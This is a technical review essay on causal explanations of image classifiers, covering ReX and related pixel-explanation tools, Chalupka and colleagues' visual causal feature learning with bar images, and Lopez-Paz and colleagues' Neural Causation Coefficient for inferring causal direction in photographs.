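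Two further measures track the classifier's score as pixels appear or disappear. An insertion curve plots the score of the original class as pixels are added to a blank image, from most to least important. A good ranking should raise the score early, giving a large area under the curve. Chockler and colleagues divide the scores by the classifier's confidence in the full image, so the area can exceed 1 if partly uncovered images score higher than the full one. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, ReX reached 1.11, ahead of every other tool. With the vision transformer, LIME beat ReX on all four image datasets, for example by 0.73 to 0.69 on ImageNet, so the abstract's claim that ReX outperforms other black-box tools on standard quality measures is too broad.

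A deletion curve is made the opposite way, by hiding the most important pixels first, and a smaller area under it is supposed to be better. ReX does poorly on this measure. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, its area was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for GradientSHAP, which builds its map from the network's gradients.

Chockler and colleagues reply that deletion curves are a poor test when an image has several sufficient explanations. ReX finds four in a picture of a starfish, where the insertion area is 0.97 and the deletion area is 0.32. Hiding the first group of pixels leaves three others, each enough for the label "starfish". A picture of a bison with a single important region has a deletion area of only 0.1. They conclude that a low deletion area reflects the classifier and the type of image, not the quality of the explanation.

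This explains why the starfish and the bison differ, but not why ReX and GradientSHAP differ on the same images with the same classifier. That difference must come from how the two tools rank the pixels. Chockler and colleagues suggest that a low area under the deletion curve requires nearly random deletions, which break up all the explanations at once, and GradientSHAP's maps are diffuse. But a ranking could also score well by finding the few pixels that are necessary for the label. Deletion curves are informative, but they don't measure whether a set of pixels is sufficient for the label, which is what ReX searches for.

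### Several explanations for one image

An image can have several sufficient explanations. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a cat that a classifier might recognise by its ears and nose, by its tail and hind paws, or by its front paws and fur. If a classifier labels a four-pixel image "green" whenever at least two pixels are green, an all-green image has six sufficient explanations, one for each pair of pixels. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening show that an image with n pixels can have as many as C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) sufficient explanations, the number of ways to choose half the pixels, which is enormous for an image of ordinary size.

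They built MultEX to find several of these sets. It computes ReX's responsibility map and places circular windows at random positions on it. If the pixels in a window are not enough to produce the label, MultEX enlarges the window and then moves it towards areas of higher responsibility. Once the pixels are enough, it applies ReX's last step inside the window to remove unnecessary pixels. Finally, it selects explanations that overlap by no more than the user allows.

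With ResNet50 and no overlap allowed, MultEX found at least two explanations for 3,590 of 3,923 ImageNet images (92%), so a single explanation usually leaves out other parts of the image that would also have been enough for the label. In one photograph labelled "racket", two sets of pixels included part of the racket and gave a confidence of about 0.23. A third revealed a fault in the classifier, because it showed only part of the player's shorts and was still labelled "racket", with a confidence of 0.25.

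These confidences are low because ReX requires only that the original label rank first, and with 1,000 classes a label can rank first with a very small share of the total confidence. When Chockler, Kelly and Kroening required each explanation to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, the number of images with more than one explanation fell to 1,871, or 48%. At its comparable setting, an earlier tool, SAG, found multiple explanations for 1,166 images.

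SAG also shows why the original label needs to be the classifier's top prediction. SAG accepts a set of patches if the original class keeps a chosen fraction of its score, even when another class scores higher. With that fraction close to zero, the original label was the top prediction for only 2% of SAG's explanations on ImageNet.

### Necessary and complete explanations

A set of pixels can be enough for a label without being needed for it. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a necessary explanation as a set whose masking changes the label while the rest of the picture stays visible, again with no smaller set inside it that does the same. A complete explanation is both enough for the label and needed for it, with nothing superfluous. The bus quadrants show how these differ:

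| The label survives if | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| quadrants 1 and 3 are both visible | {1, 3} | {1} or {3} | {1, 3} |
| quadrant 1 or quadrant 3 is visible | {1} or {3} | {1, 3} | {1, 3} |

To approximate a complete explanation, the program works on two pictures at once. It uncovers the most responsible pixels on a blank background and hides the same pixels in the original. It stops when the classifier gives the label to the first picture but no longer to the second. The user can also require the classifier's confidence on the first picture to reach a given fraction of its confidence on the original.

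The label a classifier gives after a complete explanation is hidden can be informative. In one photograph of a colobus monkey, hiding the pixels around the muzzle changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The rest of the picture was enough for the classifier to choose a monkey, but it needed the muzzle to choose colobus over guenon.

Kelly and Chockler also look for sets of pixels that reproduce the original confidence as well as the label. ResNet50 correctly labeled a full photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small sufficient explanation kept the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A complete explanation raised the confidence to about 0.76, and with those pixels hidden, ResNet50 labeled the rest of the image "toilet seat". The program then had to add pixels to lower the confidence to 0.6, which left 82% of the image visible.

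Across three classifiers and three collections of images, ReX's sufficient explanations covered about 4% of the image on average, while the complete sets, which also reproduce the original confidence, covered about 53%. A ReX explanation therefore accounts for the top label, but much of the rest of the image can affect the classifier's confidence. ReX's size advantage also almost disappears for complete sets, which covered 54% of the image with LIME's ranking and 59% with Grad-CAM's.

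### Explaining "no tumour"

A set of sufficient pixels is a poor explanation for a label like "no tumour", which means that something is absent. If a classifier labels a blank image "no tumour", the empty set of pixels already suffices, so it is the only explanation. Chockler and Halpern also point out that a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so a program has no obvious way to rank the pixels.

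Chockler and Halpern propose using medical knowledge to explain a "no tumour" label. If doctors know the smallest size a tumour can have, an explanation could be a net of healthy pixels with gaps too narrow for a tumour to fit through. An explanation could also cover only the most suspicious regions, as a radiologist might when defending a diagnosis to a colleague. Tumours are rare in the general population, so almost any pixel value goes with "no tumour" in most scans, and a single pixel would look like a good explanation. To avoid this, Chockler and Halpern recommend calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour. They do not test these proposals on scans.

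*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* instead looks for a small change to a scan that would make the classifier label it "tumour". The program starts with scans that the classifier has already labelled "tumour" and uses ReX to find an explanation for each. Given a new scan labelled "no tumour", it compares the scans pixel by pixel to find the most similar "tumour" scan. It then collects the brightness values of the pixels in that scan's explanation and marks a small rectangle in the new scan at the same position as the explanation.

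The program then moves the value of each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest collected value and runs the classifier again. If the label does not change, the program takes larger steps, and if these also fail, it tries a larger rectangle. Once the classifier outputs "tumour", the program smooths the edges of the altered area. The resulting counterfactual image is not meant to show how a tumour would have developed in this patient.

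They tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled healthy. For small changes, the version based on complete explanations did best. It changed the label for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin photographs within 0.48. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to people. A generative adversarial network and a diffusion model, which both generate whole new images, succeeded less often within these limits. When the experimenters allowed larger changes to the skin photographs, both models did better than the new method, but some of the diffusion model's images looked like a different sample.

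The result supports the claim that the method stays close to the original, but the comparison left out programs that search for the smallest change in pixel values that flips a label. Such programs would be hard to beat on closeness, but their changes often mean nothing to a person. The new method may have an advantage because its changes stay in one place and use values from scans that the classifier labelled "tumour". No clinicians took part in the study, so it is unknown whether this helps doctors.

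### Blank backgrounds and tiny patches

A photograph with 97% of its pixels masked looks very different from the pictures most classifiers were trained on, so the label might reflect how the classifier reacts to a strange input rather than which parts of the original picture it used. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) accept in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that virtually every picture ReX creates differs from the training data in this way. They reply that classifiers still label these pictures sensibly and that the pixels ReX selects almost always overlap with the outlined object.

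Their own comparison of 15 classifiers shows that the concern remains. On the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the average explanation covered 23 to 25% of the image for three Inception networks, an older convolutional design, but only 5 to 8% for three ConvNeXt networks. Kelly and colleagues suggest that size may indicate how well a classifier handles masked pictures. If so, a small explanation could mean that the classifier needs little of the object or that blank surroundings do not affect it, and we cannot tell which from the size alone. Comparing explanation sizes between classifiers is therefore risky. The problem matters less when comparing tools on one classifier, because they all use the same masked background.

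The sets are not arbitrary, though. For all 15 classifiers, images with wrong labels needed larger sets on average than images with correct ones (12.2% versus 7.5% for one ConvNeXt network). *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports a related check with a different search method, in which 10% of each image's pixels were kept and the rest set to zero. Pixels chosen at random were significantly less informative to pre-trained classifiers than pixels chosen by the search, so the choice of pixels matters as well as their number.

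*Explanations for Occluded Images* tried masking colours from black to white and found that they changed the average overlap between explanations and inserted patches by less than 4%. This suggests that the average result is stable, but individual explanations can still change, as LIME's explanation of the husky did with a different fill colour. ReX's default masking value of 0 is not necessarily black, because ReX applies it after the image has been prepared for the classifier. If the preparation subtracts the average colour, 0 represents that average.

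In medical images, a plain replacement colour may have no sensible interpretation. *MRxaI* (2023), a study of tumour detection in brain scans, found that ReX performed better than the other tools it tested, but acknowledges that replacing pixels with zero, the mean or the median is not clinically meaningful. *3D ReX* (Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues, 2025) extends the tool to three-dimensional brain scans, allows more meaningful replacement values, and tests the extended version on a classifier that detects strokes.

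Kelly and Chockler offer a more general remedy. Their definitions allow any replacement for the hidden pixels, including another photograph, and can require a set of pixels to keep the label against several backgrounds. This would exclude explanations that work only against one colour. However, their experiments replaced hidden pixels only with the value 0, so the existing results show which sets of pixels are enough against that background, but not how many of them would keep the label against others.

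Even a set of pixels that kept its label against every background might tell a person little. ReX's explanation for one ladybird covers less than 1% of the photograph. Kelly and colleagues admit that it is not always obvious how well such small sets would work as explanations for people, so they mostly avoid the word "explanation". Chockler and colleagues answer that an explanation should reveal the information a classifier uses, even if it is not intuitive. The example of the tennis player's shorts supports their view, because a patch that makes no sense to a person can expose a fault.

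But a patch shows where the information is, but not what it is. Suppose the patch from the ladybird contains some red, a black spot and the curved edge between them. The classifier may respond to the colour, the spot or the curve, and a pixel mask hides or reveals all three together. Finding out which one matters requires changing one while keeping the others fixed.

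## Bar images: building a causal variable out of pixels

Chalupka and colleagues group whole images by their effect, whereas a pixel mask selects parts of an image. Each group is one value of a new variable, called a macro-variable, which is a function of many pixels at once. An example is whether the image contains a horizontal bar. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* introduced the first formal method for constructing such a causal variable from pixels. The method applies to anything that responds to images, including people, animals, neurons and robots.

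### A bar that acts and a bar that predicts

The main example uses black-and-white images. A horizontal bar is a complete row of black pixels, and a vertical bar is a complete column. Two independent hidden causes, H₁ and H₂, are each on half the time. If H₁ is on, the image contains a vertical bar, and if H₂ is on, it contains a horizontal bar. The other pixels are random. An observer then sees the image and either shows a certain behaviour (T = 1) or does not (T = 0).

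The horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. The vertical bar has no effect, but H₁, which produces it, also acts on the behaviour directly and is therefore a confounder. Suppose that

P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.5 × (horizontal bar) + 0.3 × H₁,

where the bar and H₁ each count as 1 if present and 0 if not. In images that nobody has altered, a vertical bar appears exactly when H₁ is on. The behaviour follows 65% of the images with a vertical bar and 35% of those without one, so the bar is a useful sign. Painting a vertical bar into an image leaves H₁ as it was and changes nothing.

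Whether a feature is a cause depends on the behaviour in question. Chalupka and colleagues give the example of a barometer, whose needle predicts the weather but does not affect it. But the needle may well cause someone to pack an umbrella.

### Two ways of sorting the images

The observational partition puts two images in the same class if the behaviour is equally likely after either of them in unaltered data. The causal partition does the same with the probabilities that result when an experimenter swaps in the image and leaves the hidden causes alone. Chalupka and colleagues write this manipulation of the pixels as man(I = i) and keep the do-notation for macro-variables. The two probabilities are

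P(T | I = i) = Σ_h P(T | i, h) P(h | i),

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σ_h P(T | i, h) P(h),

where h runs over the states of the hidden causes. They differ only in the last factor, because an inserted image, like a painted shadow, is no evidence about its usual causes. For example, an unaltered image with only a horizontal bar shows that H₁ is off, so the behaviour has probability 0.6. If an experimenter inserts the same image, H₁ is still on half the time, and the probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75.

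| Bars in the image | Observed P(T = 1) | P(T = 1) after manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| horizontal only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Images fall into four classes under observation but only two under manipulation. The visual cause, C, is the variable whose values correspond to the causal classes, here whether the image contains a horizontal bar. The spurious correlate, S, distinguishes the observational classes within each causal class, here by whether there is a vertical bar. Chalupka and colleagues prove that C and S together predict the behaviour as well as the whole image does, and that no variable with less entropy, a measure of information, can do so. The presence or absence of the two bars amounts to 2 bits, compared with 100 for an image of only 10 by 10 black or white pixels.

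Setting C to a new value means switching to an image with that value of C and the same value of S. But C and S may be properties of the same pixels, such as overall brightness and the presence of a shape, in which case it may be impossible to change one without changing the other.

Confounding can distort the size of an effect without producing extra classes. Suppose an image is either all white or all black, white replaces the horizontal bar in the formula, and the hidden cause makes white much more likely (0.9 when it is on and 0.1 when it is off). The observed probabilities are then 0.87 for white and 0.13 for black, while manipulation gives 0.75 and 0.25. Both partitions separate white from black, so there is no spurious correlate, yet the observed difference of 0.74 overstates the true effect of 0.5. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which means C can carry some predictive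 information that is not causal.

### One experiment per class

There are about 10³⁰ black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, too many to test separately. By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, the causal partition in almost all systems of this kind is a coarsening of the observational one, meaning that each causal class consists of one or more complete observational classes. An experimenter can therefore learn the observational classes from existing data and manipulate one image from each. In the bar example, the four experiments give probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. The experimenter merges the classes with equal results, labels all the images accordingly and trains a network to predict the causal class of new ones. Each experiment still needs repeated trials, because it estimates a probability.

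"Almost all" here means that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible probabilities. Suppose the horizontal bar adds a to the probability of the behaviour and H₁ adds b. Images with only a vertical bar then have an observed probability of 0.1 + b, and images with only a horizontal bar have 0.1 + a. If a and b are both 0.3, the two groups fall into one observational class, although manipulation gives 0.25 for the first and 0.55 for the second. The theorem fails in this case, but the failure requires a = b exactly, and the points where a = b form a line with no area in the square of all possible pairs.

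The general proof follows the same idea. If two images have different causal effects, setting their observed probabilities equal gives a polynomial equation in the probabilities that define the system. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set with zero volume, so the proof needs only one case in which the equation fails. Because there are finitely many pairs of images, the exceptions for all pairs together also have zero volume. The argument resembles the usual defence of faithfulness, the assumption in causal discovery that independence in the data reflects a missing arrow rather than an exact cancellation.

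However, the original theorem has an error. It holds the observational partition fixed and states that almost all systems with that partition obey the rule. Suppose images A and B each have only a horizontal bar. Both appear naturally only when H₁ is off, and both have an observed probability of 0.6. Their causal effects also depend on what would happen if somebody showed them while H₁ was on. If the probability would then be 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, manipulation gives 0.75 for A and 0.65 for B. These two unseen probabilities can differ even though the observed ones match, and almost any choice of them breaks the rule.

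The 2017 version of the theorem instead fixes the causal partition and the confounding partition, which groups images that are equally likely under every state of the hidden causes. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) restates this version and extends it to continuous data. With both partitions fixed, images from different causal classes share an observed probability only by coincidence. So the shortcut assumes that equal probabilities in the data come from real similarities in effect. Testing a second or third image from each class would check this assumption with little extra work.

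Near-coincidences also cause trouble and, unlike exact ones, they occupy a nonzero volume of parameter space. If a is 0.31 and b is 0.3, two causally different groups have observed probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error only with about 19,000 images from each group. With less data, an algorithm could easily merge the groups, and a single experiment would then give half the images the wrong causal label.

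The shortcut is most attractive where experiments are expensive or impossible. In his thesis, *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, Chalupka (2017) reports that the method rediscovered a known mechanism in climate data, involving the winds and surface temperatures of the Pacific and the warm phase called El Niño. He presents the result as a causal hypothesis because the data were observational.

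### Changing an image as little as possible

Once a network can predict the causal class, it can help to change it. The manipulator function takes an image i and a desired class k and returns the most similar image in that class:

M_C(i, k) = the image j with C(j) = k that minimises d(i, j).

For the distance d, Chalupka and colleagues chose the ordinary straight-line distance between lists of pixel values. The function is meant to leave everything else in the image alone, but its definition includes no check on whether the spurious correlate has changed. Suppose an image has one horizontal and one vertical bar. Whitening any pixel in the horizontal bar removes that bar, because a bar must be complete. Whitening the pixel where the bars cross removes both bars, and the distance is the same. The behaviour has probability 0.25 after either change, but only a change that keeps the vertical bar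 is a proper intervention on C.

An algorithm learns the function in rounds. It trains a network on images with known causal classes, picks some of these images and searches for altered versions by minimising

(1 − α) |C(j) − k| + α d(i, j),

where α sets how much a small change matters compared with reaching the right class. It then finds out the true effect of each altered image, adds the image and the answer to the training data, and starts the next round.

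In the first experiment, each image had at most one horizontal and one vertical bar, with random noise in about 3% of its pixels. The first network had learned from correctly labelled images, yet almost 40% of its alterations failed to change the horizontal bar as intended. After twenty rounds, about 6% failed, and the alterations disturbed fewer irrelevant pixels. The final manipulator added and removed horizontal bars but left vertical ones alone, although these were strongly correlated with the behaviour. The high initial failure rate is a reason to be cautious about any explanation that relies on a network's output for altered images. Chalupka and colleagues compare the failures to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The test was easy, though, because the researchers had written the program that generated the images and could look up the right answers.

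The second experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with people as the behaving system. The behaviour was answering yes to a question such as "Does this image contain the digit '7'?" Chalupka and colleagues trained ten networks, one for each digit. Each network altered 1,000 images, changing its own digit into something else or another digit into its own. In every round, 200 paid annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk typed in the digit they saw, or a question mark. Five people judged each image, and the majority answer was used.

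The networks' first attempts changed the images too little to convince people. Over successive rounds, the error fell but the alterations grew larger, because turning a 9 into a 0 requires removing and adding whole strokes. The annotators' answers provided information about images that were not in the original collection, which the first network lacked.

### When the behaviour is a classifier's output

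Chalupka and colleagues say that MNIST, like any standard vision dataset, is already causal data, because people assign the labels in an experimental setting. An annotator sees only the image, so nothing that produced the image can affect the label except through the image. If the label instead recorded which digit the writer intended, that intention would be a common cause of the image and the label.

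The same reasoning applies even more clearly to a trained classifier. What follows is a deduction from the definitions above and not one of the paper's results. Let T be the classifier's output, T = f(I). The scene affects f(I) only through the pixels, so P(T | i, h) is the same for every state h of the hidden causes. Both sums then reduce to the same number:

P(T | I = i) = P(T | man(I = i)).

There is no confounding between an image and the output of a classifier that reads only the image. The observational and causal partitions therefore coincide exactly for every such classifier, without the Causal Coarsening Theorem or its assumptions, and there is no spurious correlate. This would not hold for a program that also read, for example, the photograph's location, because the location affects the image too.

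Two images belong to the same causal class exactly when the classifier gives them the same output. The visual cause of the output is therefore the classifier's output function, f.

This can turn a spurious correlate into a cause. Suppose a network learns to predict the behaviour in the bar example perfectly, so that its score is 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9. Adding a vertical bar next to a horizontal one raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9. The vertical bar therefore causes the prediction but not the behaviour, like the shadows in the street photographs. Which bars count as causes also depends on which output we consider. If the network outputs "yes" whenever the score is above 0.5, the horizontal bar alone determines the label.

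The theory gives an understandable explanation for the bar images only because the researchers put the bars there. A photograph classifier has no comparable set of known features. Under the theory, a picture gets the label "ladybug" because it belongs to the set of pictures that get that label, which is correct and complete but uninformative. A better algorithm would not help, since f already contains exactly the information that matters for the output. An informative explanation also needs to describe f in terms that people know.

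Named concepts such as "red", "spotted" or "contains wheels" can provide one, though not an exact one. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) use a modified version of the bar images in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. They call their graph of concepts "an intentionally coarse approximation to the real prediction process", because the classifier computes its output from the pixels. They argue that the approximation is worthwhile because a wing's shape and its pattern occupy the same part of a bird picture, so a map of important pixels cannot show which of them the classifier uses. Concepts also reintroduce confounding, since one concept may appear to affect the output only because it accompanies another that does.

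### Groups whose members differ

A concept usually groups images that a classifier scores differently. In the bar example, "contains a horizontal bar" covers images with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, so "add a horizontal bar" has no single effect on the score. Total cholesterol has the same problem. Chalupka requires each value of a macro-variable to have one well-defined effect. That effect may be probabilistic, but it must not depend on lower-level details.

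Few everyday concepts meet this requirement. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) extended the theory to cases where the effect isn't defined in advance either. Their version of the theorem also fixes only the observational partitions, so the same objection applies. They simulated 100 neurons. A horizontal bar made some of them fire together in a pulse, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a rhythm, each with probability 0.8. From 10,000 images and the resulting recordings, their algorithm recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response. It also ignored a strong rhythm in the remaining neurons that was unrelated to the images.

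"Horizontal bar" and "pulse" are coarser than these four-valued variables, and Chalupka and colleagues call them subsidiary. The horizontal bar is a subsidiary cause of the pulse because it always has the same effect on it. The vertical bar is not a subsidiary cause of the pulse, because an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 or 0, depending on whether it also has a horizontal bar. They add that almost all systems have no subsidiary causes, and that finding some is a strong sign of separate mechanisms. This is a reason not to expect a photograph classifier to respond to each concept separately, unless training has given it such a structure.

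Even the finest grouping may not simplify anything, because if every image has a slightly different effect, each one forms its own class, as Huang and colleagues point out. A classifier that returns a finely graded score probably comes close to this. Huang and colleagues also prove that groupings with approximately stable average effects always exist. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) objects that the original rule groups images without regard to practical purposes. Somebody who needs to know only whether a score exceeds 0.5 has no reason to separate 0.75 from 0.76. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) places the macro-variables of Chalupka and colleagues in a wider family, as the special case in which a summary keeps full control over the effect and has exactly as many values as there are causal classes.

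Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, accept groups whose members have different effects and change what it means to intervene on them. Their example has two cheap insurance plans. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second, so "choose a cheap plan" is ambiguous. They interpret it as a random choice between the plans, weighted by how often each company sells them. At one company, 80% of the cheap plans are of the first kind, and the probability of success is

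0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

At the other company, the shares are reversed and the result is 0.26. The intervention is now well defined, but its effect depends on the company, even though the company does not affect claims once the exact plan is known. The graph therefore needs an arrow from company to claim.

They tested the need for such arrows on coloured handwritten digits. The high-level model described each image only as light or dark, and the task was to estimate how the shade affects a label for the colour, given the digit. A model with the additional arrow improved steadily and had lower error than a model that worked on the full images, while a model without the arrow never learned the right answer, however many samples it had.

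The same repair works for a concept in photographs. "Contains wheels" can have a definite effect on a classifier if we average over the kinds of wheels and surroundings that occur in some collection of photographs. The effect then depends on both the classifier and the collection. An arrow in a graph of concepts may reflect details that the concepts leave out, without any direct influence in the scene.

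## Cars and wheels: looking for causal direction in photographs

A collection of photographs shows which concepts occur together, but not the direction of the causal arrow between them. In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) tried to infer that direction from such a collection, without altering any of the scenes. Their paper introduced the well-known example in which the presence of a car causes the presence of wheels. Chalupka and colleagues had used experiments to find which changes to an image alter its label, whereas Lopez-Paz and colleagues studied the data-generating graph, which concerns the things in front of the camera.

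### The car on the bridge

In a photograph of a car crossing a bridge over a river, somebody could remove the car without changing the bridge or the river, but removing the bridge would leave the car floating above the water. In this sense the bridge is a cause of the car's presence, though not the only one, and the car does not cause the bridge's presence.

In another photograph, the car may be driving under the bridge and would remain if somebody removed the bridge. The 2017 conference version of the paper accounts for such differences by counting images. Lopez-Paz and colleagues define C(A, B) as the number of images in which the objects of category B would disappear if somebody removed the objects of category A. They say that objects of category A cause the presence of objects of category B if C(A, B) is sufficiently greater than C(B, A). If 100 photographs each show a bridge and a car,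 and the car is on the bridge in 60 of them, then C(bridge, car) is 60 and C(car, bridge) is 0. The paper attributes these asymmetries to "causal dispositions", a philosophical term for the powers of objects, such as a bridge's power to support a car.

Each count depends on what would have happened in scenes that never existed, so a program cannot compute it from the photographs. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had no ground-truth labels for causal dispositions, so they used an indirect test that sorts features in two ways. A feature here is a property of the scene, such as the presence of something wheel-like, that a neural network represents with a number.

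The first sorting is by place. Object features respond mostly to what is inside a box drawn around the object of interest, and context features respond mostly to what is outside it. The second sorting is by causal direction. Causal features bring about the presence of the object, and anticausal features are brought about by it. The paper's examples for a car are:

| | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|
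| Object feature | (no example) | wheels |
| Context feature | asphalt | the car's shadow |

Lopez-Paz and colleagues hypothesized that object features and anticausal features are statistically linked, because many of the things an object adds to a scene are its own parts. They expected little or no link between context features and causal features, because the surroundings can be either causes or effects.

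Lopez-Paz and colleagues also had a practical reason to look for causal direction. Most pictures of cars contain roads, so a classifier can use the road to recognise the car. They ask whether it should give a low "car" score to a car sinking in the ocean. Doing so may raise average accuracy on ordinary pictures, but would be a bad rule for a program meant to help rescue the driver. They expect causal relations to change less than correlations from one collection of pictures to another.

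### How noise can show direction

Correlation is symmetric, so it can't show which of two variables causes the other. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, list the possible reasons for a dependence between X and Y. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, a common cause may affect both, or which cases people collected may depend on both. Several of these can hold at once. To choose between the first two, a method has to assume something about how causes produce effects.

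A common choice is the additive noise model,

Y = f(X) + E,

where f is some function and the noise E is independent of the cause X. Suppose people set a thermostat to 18, 19 or 20 degrees equally often, and the room ends up one degree too cold, exactly right or one degree too warm, also equally often. Predicting the temperature from the setting gives errors of −1, 0 and 1 for every setting. Predicting the setting from the temperature gives a different pattern:

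| Room temperature | Possible settings | Best guess | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 18 | 18, 19 | 18.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| 19 | 18, 19, 20 | 19 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 20 | 19, 20 | 19.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| 21 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The errors now depend on the temperature, so "setting = function of temperature + independent noise" does not fit the data. Only the model that runs from setting to temperature fits. An algorithm can use this by fitting a curve in each direction and choosing the direction whose errors depend less on the input.

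The trace disappears if f is a straight line and both the cause and the noise follow a bell curve. If each has a variance of 1 and Y = X + E, the formulas of Mooij and colleagues give X = Y/2 plus noise that is independent of Y and has a variance of 1/2. The two models predict the same data but different effects of interventions. In the first, turning the thermostat changes the temperature, while in the second, heating the room with a stove changes the thermostat setting.

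Lopez-Paz and colleagues describe another trace, which does not depend on noise. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and Y = X². A tenth of the X values lie below 0.1, so a tenth of the Y values are crowded below 0.01, where the curve is flat. The distribution of the effect therefore reflects the shape of the curve, while the distribution of the cause does not. The researchers call such traces causal footprints. Since any hand-made list of footprints would be incomplete, they trained a neural network to recognise them.

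### The Neural Causation Coefficient

The Neural Causation Coefficient, or NCC, takes a scatterplot of two variables and estimates which one is the cause. It has the form

NCC = ψ( (1/m) Σ_j φ(x_j, y_j) ),

where m is the number of points. A small neural network φ turns each point into a list of numbers. The program averages these lists over all the points, so their order does not matter, and a second small network ψ turns the average into a value between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means that X causes Y, and a value near 1 means that Y causes X.

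The two possible orders of the variables should give opposite answers, so the program runs the network on both and combines the results:

P(X → Y) = ½ (1 − NCC(x, y) + NCC(y, x)).

If the network returns 0.2 for one order and 0.7 for the other, the combined probability is 0.75 for X → Y and 0.25 for Y → X. The running time is proportional to the number of points, whereas for the leading additive-noise methods it grows with the cube of that number.

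Real pairs with a known causal direction are scarce, so Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained the network on artificial ones. For each scatterplot, a program drew the values of the cause from a mixture of one to five bell curves. To produce the effect, it drew a random smooth curve through four or five points, applied it to the cause and added noise whose spread could vary along the curve. Each scatterplot appeared in training twice, once in each order of the two variables, with opposite labels. Training took 10,000 steps of 32 scatterplots each.

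The test used the Tübingen pairs, a hand-collected set of 100 real cause-effect pairs that Mooij and colleagues took from 37 datasets. One pair is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations, where altitude is the cause. NCC got the direction right for 79% of the pairs. The previous best method, which Lopez-Paz and other colleagues developed in *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference* (2015), got 75%. It had scored 81.61% on 82 pairs from an older version of the collection, so Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran it again on the new one. The additive-noise method that Mooij and colleagues counted among the best got 63%, with an uncertainty of 10 points.

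NCC is clearly better than guessing, but its lead over the 2015 method is small. An accuracy of 79% on 100 independent pairs would have a standard error of about 4 points, and pairs from the same dataset are not fully independent. NCC's test was stricter in one respect, because its developers chose its settings using only artificial data, whereas the artificial data for the 2015 method was adjusted to resemble the unlabelled test pairs.

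Others have reached similar accuracy. An unofficial reimplementation by euphoria0-0, *Neural Causation Coefficient*, got 78.74% on the Tübingen pairs. A method in *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2023), which also allows the spread of the noise to vary, got 82% weighted accuracy on 99 of the pairs, using the weights Mooij and colleagues recommend.

### Twenty classes and 512 features

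For the image experiment, Lopez-Paz and colleagues used 99,309 photographs of everyday scenes from Microsoft COCO. The photographs showed objects from 20 classes, including cars, buses, dogs, people and sofas. An 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave each photograph 512 feature scores. A second network, trained on the VOC2012 photographs, gave each photograph one score per class.

NCC received a scatterplot for each of the 10,240 pairings of a class with a feature, with one point per photograph showing the feature's score and the class's score. One feature usually has only a weak relation to one class, so Lopez-Paz and colleagues used a version of NCC that they had also trained to output ½ for unrelated variables. This version also got 79% on the Tübingen pairs. For each class, they recorded the 1% of features that looked most causal and the 1% that looked most anticausal, about five of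 each.

They then measured how far each feature depended on the object and on its surroundings. For each photograph and class, they made one version with the pixels inside the object's boxes blacked out, which left only the context, and another with the pixels outside the boxes blacked out, which left only the object. If f_jl is the score of feature l for photograph j, and f^c_jl and f^o_jl are its scores for the context-only and object-only versions, the two ratios are

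object score: s^o_l = Σ_j |f^c_jl − f_jl| / Σ_j |f_jl|,

context score: s^c_l = Σ_j |f^o_jl − f_jl| / Σ_j |f_jl|.

The object score is large if the feature changes a lot when the object is removed. For example, if a feature has values of 4 and 2 on two photographs and falls to 1 on both without the object, its object score is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. A score can exceed 1 because a feature's value may change sign.

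With the top 1% of features, the anticausal ones had a higher average object score than the causal ones in all 20 classes, and with the top 20%, they did in 16 of 20. The context scores did not differ consistently. When Lopez-Paz and colleagues replaced the NCC score with the correlation coefficient, or with its absolute value, the pattern for object scores disappeared. The result therefore depends on something in the scatterplots other than the strength of the correlation.

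They calculate the probability of getting 20 out of 20 by chance as 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The same calculation gives about 0.6% for 16 or more out of 20. Both figures assume that the classes are independent, but they all share the same 512 features and many of the same photographs. If "bus" and "car" depend on similar features, for instance, their results are likely to agree. The true probabilities are probably higher, though a pattern in all 20 classes is still hard to dismiss as chance.

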